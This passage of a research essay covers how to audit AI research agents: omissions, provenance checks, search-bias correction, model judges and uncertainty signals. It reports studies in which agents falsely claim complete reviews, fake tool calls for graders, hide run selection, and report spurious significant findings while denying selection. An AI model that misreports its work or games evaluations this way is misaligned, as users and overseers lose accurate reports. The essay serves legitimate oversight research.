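
Reading the citations more carefully can't help much, because a reviewer who caught every bad inference would catch only 33.5 errors in total. If an independent search raises the share of omissions caught to 50%, the total rises to 59, made up of 24 bad inferences and 35 omissions.

The errors the reviewer catches are also a misleading sample of the agent's errors. Bad inferences make up 24 of the 27.5 caught errors (87%) but only 30% of all errors. A company that used these reviews to decide what to fix would work on the agent's reasoning, even though 66.5 of the 72.5 errors the reviewer missed were omissions.

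The benefit of the search depends on the mix of errors. With 30 omissions and 70 bad inferences, reading the citations catches 57.5 errors and adding the search raises this to 71, a gain of 13.5 instead of 31.5. The benefit also depends on how independent the search is. A second agent that uses the same search engine can find passages the first agent didn't search for, but not passages the engine can't retrieve.

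### What the logs of research agents contain

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on 268 questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, the same source Gumus used. In the main condition, a filter removed the reviews from the agents' search results. The researchers split each answer and each expert conclusion into single facts, then combined the accuracy of the agent's facts and its coverage of the experts' facts into a score from 0 to 1. The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. The experts' own conclusions, submitted as answers on a sample of 100 questions, scored 0.95.

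The researchers then read 20 of the logs and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of retrieval or source selection in 6, so at least four logs contained both. Agents claimed that a treatment worked when the evidence was "very uncertain", sometimes after retrieving the review that described it that way. They also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. A separate reading of 30 answers included one in which Gemini 3 Pro claimed "high-quality evidence" for the heart benefits of the DASH diet, although the Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

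These figures count logs, and one log can hold many errors, so they don't mean that 90% of the errors were inference failures. The count of retrieval failures may also be too low. Jung and colleagues note that even the stronger models covered the evidence incompletely, but a log doesn't list the studies an agent never found, so a reader will spot an exaggerated claim more easily than a missing trial.

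In one answer, o3-deep-research stated that early surgery for a type of brain haemorrhage brought no significant improvement in survival or recovery, and named two large trials. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery may improve both. A reviewer who opened only those two trials might have found nothing wrong. The answer alone also doesn't show whether the agent misread the wider evidence or never found it.

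Reviewing a fixed set of files avoids this problem because the researchers know everything the agent could have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on tasks such as a security audit of a billing service, with one to four defects planted in each set of files. All the files fit in the models' contexts, but agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Given the total number of missed defects, these rates imply that agents had not read all the evidence for about 80% of the defects they missed.

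Omissions were the main kind of error in this study, while synthesis failures were the main kind in the health logs. The tasks were very different, but so was the researchers' ability to see what the agents had left out.

### Auditing the whole run

Auditors who have the full record of a run can check more than the final report. Besides the spread of early errors, Zhan and colleagues measured three problems in six research agents: unsupported claims, parts of the user's request that the agent neglected, and relevant evidence that the agent retrieved but didn't use. They chose their 100 queries partly because two other agents had done badly on similar ones, so the error rates they report are for hard cases.

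Depending on the agent, 10–15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved, and another 7–21% cited the wrong document. A reader could catch many of these by opening the citations. Unused evidence is visible only in the record of the run. To measure it, Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved text by topic and ranked the groups by relevance. Each group that an agent ignored added a penalty:

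size of the group × number of lower-ranked groups used / rank of the group

An agent that ignores a group of six passages ranked second, while using three less relevant groups, receives a penalty of 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. If the ignored group is ranked sixth and the agent uses one lower-ranked group, the penalty is 6 × 1 / 6 = 1. As a share of the worst possible total, the penalties ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's open-source agent to 0.48 for Grok.

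The agents used far fewer passages from later searches, even when the later results were more relevant. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. This is a concern for oversight because a single dissenting study would usually form a small group. But ignoring a passage is not always a mistake, because a report can't include everything and a relevant passage may add nothing new.

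The audit also depended on what each company chose to show. Grok's web interface did not display the model's planning, so the researchers could not score it.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that agents record which sources support each claim and through which reasoning steps. They suggest four measures:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace back to sources.
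- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Some researchers argue that ordinary logs are inadequate because they record actions without reasons. In one case, a system called The AI Scientist reported that it had made training more efficient when its experiment had used 23% more computation. Its logs showed which code ran, but not why the system treated the result as a success. Evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

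Verifying a numerical claim requires checking that the number comes from the right result, not just that it appears in the files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these. Their checker also tests whether the surrounding words identify the right result. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A failure to certify is therefore a reason for a person to check the claim, but only weak evidence that the number is wrong.

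These audits mainly catch bad inferences and misreported evidence. The measures that Rasheed and colleagues propose cover only sources the agent retrieved. If an agent found the six favourable trials but missed the unfavourable seventh, every claim could trace to a supporting source, with no conflict to report, and the audit would find nothing wrong even though the report was one-sided.

### Correcting for a one-sided search

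Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, address this gap by estimating what a whole collection supports from the few documents an agent opened. Each document gets a score between −1 (strongly against a claim) and 1 (strongly for it), and the aim is to recover the average over the collection. Their method gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. In its simplest form, for a single opened document, the estimate is

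score of the document / (number of documents × probability of opening it)

Suppose five supporting documents score 1 and five opposing documents score −1, so the true average is 0. The agent opens one document, with a probability of 0.18 for each supporting document and 0.02 for each opposing one. It therefore opens a supporting document 90% of the time, and the average score of what it reads is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With the correction, a supporting document counts as 1 / (10 × 0.18) ≈ 0.56 and an opposing one as −1 / (10 × 0.02) = −5. The average is then 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 5 ≈ 0, which matches the true average.

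Any one estimate can still be far off, as the −5 shows. Xiao and colleagues reduce this problem by predicting a score for every document, including the unopened ones, and pulling the estimate towards the average prediction. On 200 questions from medical reviews, their full method's average error was 9.2% smaller than the error from averaging the documents read. In tests with a public research agent, the reduction was 60.1%.

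If the agent had no chance of opening some documents, the method gives a range for the overall average. For example, if the 80% of documents it could have opened average 0.3, the overall average lies between 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44.

This audit needs a fixed collection and a record of how likely the agent was to open each document, which a list of visited pages doesn't provide. It also can't measure how much the search distorted what the agent read. If two searches of the same collection lead to very different reading but both yield a corrected estimate of 0, comparing the estimates won't show that difference. Measuring the distortion requires changing how the agent searches and running it again.

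### Model judges and their own beliefs

Because people can't read every log, developers often use another model as the judge. The judge's stored knowledge can interfere when it compares an answer with a text. In a small test on 50 answers, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the recorded one. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

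In one case, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home. The passage said most people can, but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answering model repeated the passage, including the claim that home treatment works, which matched the recorded answer of "yes". GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That objection is medically reasonable, but the judge's task was to compare the response with the recorded answer. An audit that relied on this verdict would count the answering model's faithful reading of a bad document as a model error.

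Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make the problem worse. The more relevant evidence is GPT-5.2's 31-point loss on questions that it had to answer only from an implausible passage, although they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. They point instead to its steep drop when it had to ignore a plausible passage. In that test the passage overrode stored knowledge, whereas the biased judge let stored knowledge override the text it was given.

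Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewing agents often receive the same material as the agent that wrote the report, so they check the report's consistency but don't detect what is missing. They may also be too lenient. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the research agents' internal reviewers mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that human experts rejected unambiguously. The choice of judge also matters. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, in a different set-up, regrade 30 papers for integrity, it passed twice as many as the original judge.

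### Signs of failure in the model's uncertainty

Some reasoning failures may be detectable without a judge. Before writing each token, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If the top two get 0.95 and 0.03, the model is nearly certain, but if they get 0.50 and 0.45, it is almost evenly split between them. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) calculated several measures from these probabilities, over both the opening part of a model's written reasoning and the whole of it, and tested how well each predicted a wrong final answer.

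Researchers studied 23 combinations of models and problem sets in maths, science and coding. In 14, an early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than the full reasoning did. They call these *committed failures* and interpret them as the model settling on a wrong path early. In the other nine, which they call *persistent uncertainty*, the full reasoning was generally the best predictor.

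The difference between the two kinds of error could affect *self-consistency*, a common check that involves giving a model the same question several times and treating agreement among its answers as a sign that they are right. If the model goes wrong in the same way each time, its answers will agree and the check will miss the error.

However, the evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is thin. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the early part's average advantage in the 14 combinations was only 0.013. The advantage was positive in all 14 because the researchers called a combination committed only if the early part did better. They also compared the two checks directly in three combinations, one of which was committed. Agreement between repeated answers scored about 0.78 at predicting failure, while uncertainty within one answer scored about 0.42. Using both scored slightly higher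 than agreement alone, but there were so few failures that the gain could be due to chance.

None of these problems required the model to search for evidence. A model that has read only the six favourable trials can be certain and consistent, so neither check is likely to reveal the missing trial. Like ContextCite, the uncertainty measures need probabilities that some commercial models don't provide.

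### Deliberate and accidental omission

An agent that found the seventh trial, read it and left it out could write the same report, word for word, as an agent that never found it.

A complete log can distinguish some of these cases. If no search returned the trial and the agent opened no page about it, the agent could have learned of it only from training. If the full text entered the context, the model had access to it, but the log doesn't show whether the text affected the model's reasoning or why the report omits the trial. The model may have judged the trial unreliable, run short of space, or left it out to keep the account simple.

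The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a grader to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by comparing an agent's report of its work with the record of what it did. Agents left files unread in 774 runs. They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, although the prompt asked them to explain how they scoped the review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that read at least part of every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew not to rely on the review.

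The agents had a record of their actions in context, so missing evidence can't explain the false claims. The claims could still be careless summaries. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this.

Written reasoning sometimes gives stronger evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the disallowed selection. A transcript that showed no such awareness would prove little, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

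Selection also shows up over many runs. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time, whereas a single test at the usual threshold would produce one 5% of the time. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^k, so 54% corresponds to choosing the best of about 15 tests and 88% to the best of about 41. The request for one compelling finding encouraged this selection, but the agents' accounts of what they did were also unreliable, as some selected heavily while claiming that they had not. The paper proposes running the agent repeatedly, estimating how strongly it selects, and correcting the result, which doesn't require explaining why it selects.

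*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) applies a similar idea to published research by having AI agents repeat each analysis with other defensible choices. In one paper, the published choice of sample was the only one of several variants to produce a significant result. The study says this pattern doesn't establish selective reporting or intent, and leaves that judgement to people.

Matched runs could help explain why an AI agent left a trial out of its report. A researcher could give the agent the seventh trial in two versions, one with a favourable result and one with an unfavourable result, keeping the length, format and position the same. If the agent mentions the favourable version in 90 of 100 runs and the unfavourable one in 30, the result is affecting whether the agent reports the trial, and accidental omission is a poor explanation. The test would still not show whether the agent meant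 to mislead or had learned to trust results that fit the rest of its evidence. The user gets the same one-sided report in both cases, and a better search would not fix either cause.

### Whether stronger models make the diagnosis unnecessary

Some of these errors may disappear as models improve. Newer models lose less accuracy when evidence is in the middle of a prompt, and they often finish more of the work. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 read something from every file in 47% of runs, compared with 25% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. On the health questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, above the earlier best of 0.337, although Jung and colleagues measured the two scores on different sets of reviews. A developer might reasonably wait for a better model rather than build an elaborate system to classify the current one's errors.

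In the invented example, using a stronger model instead of adding an independent search could be the right choice. If the stronger model halves the omissions to 35 and cuts the bad inferences from 30 to 3, about 34 errors get past the original reviewer without the search, compared with 41 for the older model with it.

But progress has been uneven. The other six recent models that Jung and colleagues tested scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the experts' facts than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.481 against 0.450), but much less of what it wrote was accurate (0.264 against 0.440). Smyth and colleagues found that when models left files unread, stronger models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as weaker ones to hide the gap.

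Rasheed and colleagues add that readers need to know which sources support a claim even when the claim is right. This matters most when someone has to defend a decision or update it after a source turns out to be wrong.

A stronger model can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. The reviewer in the example catches 27.5% of the older model's errors but only about 11% of the stronger model's 38 errors, because 35 of them are omissions, which reading the citations would not reveal.
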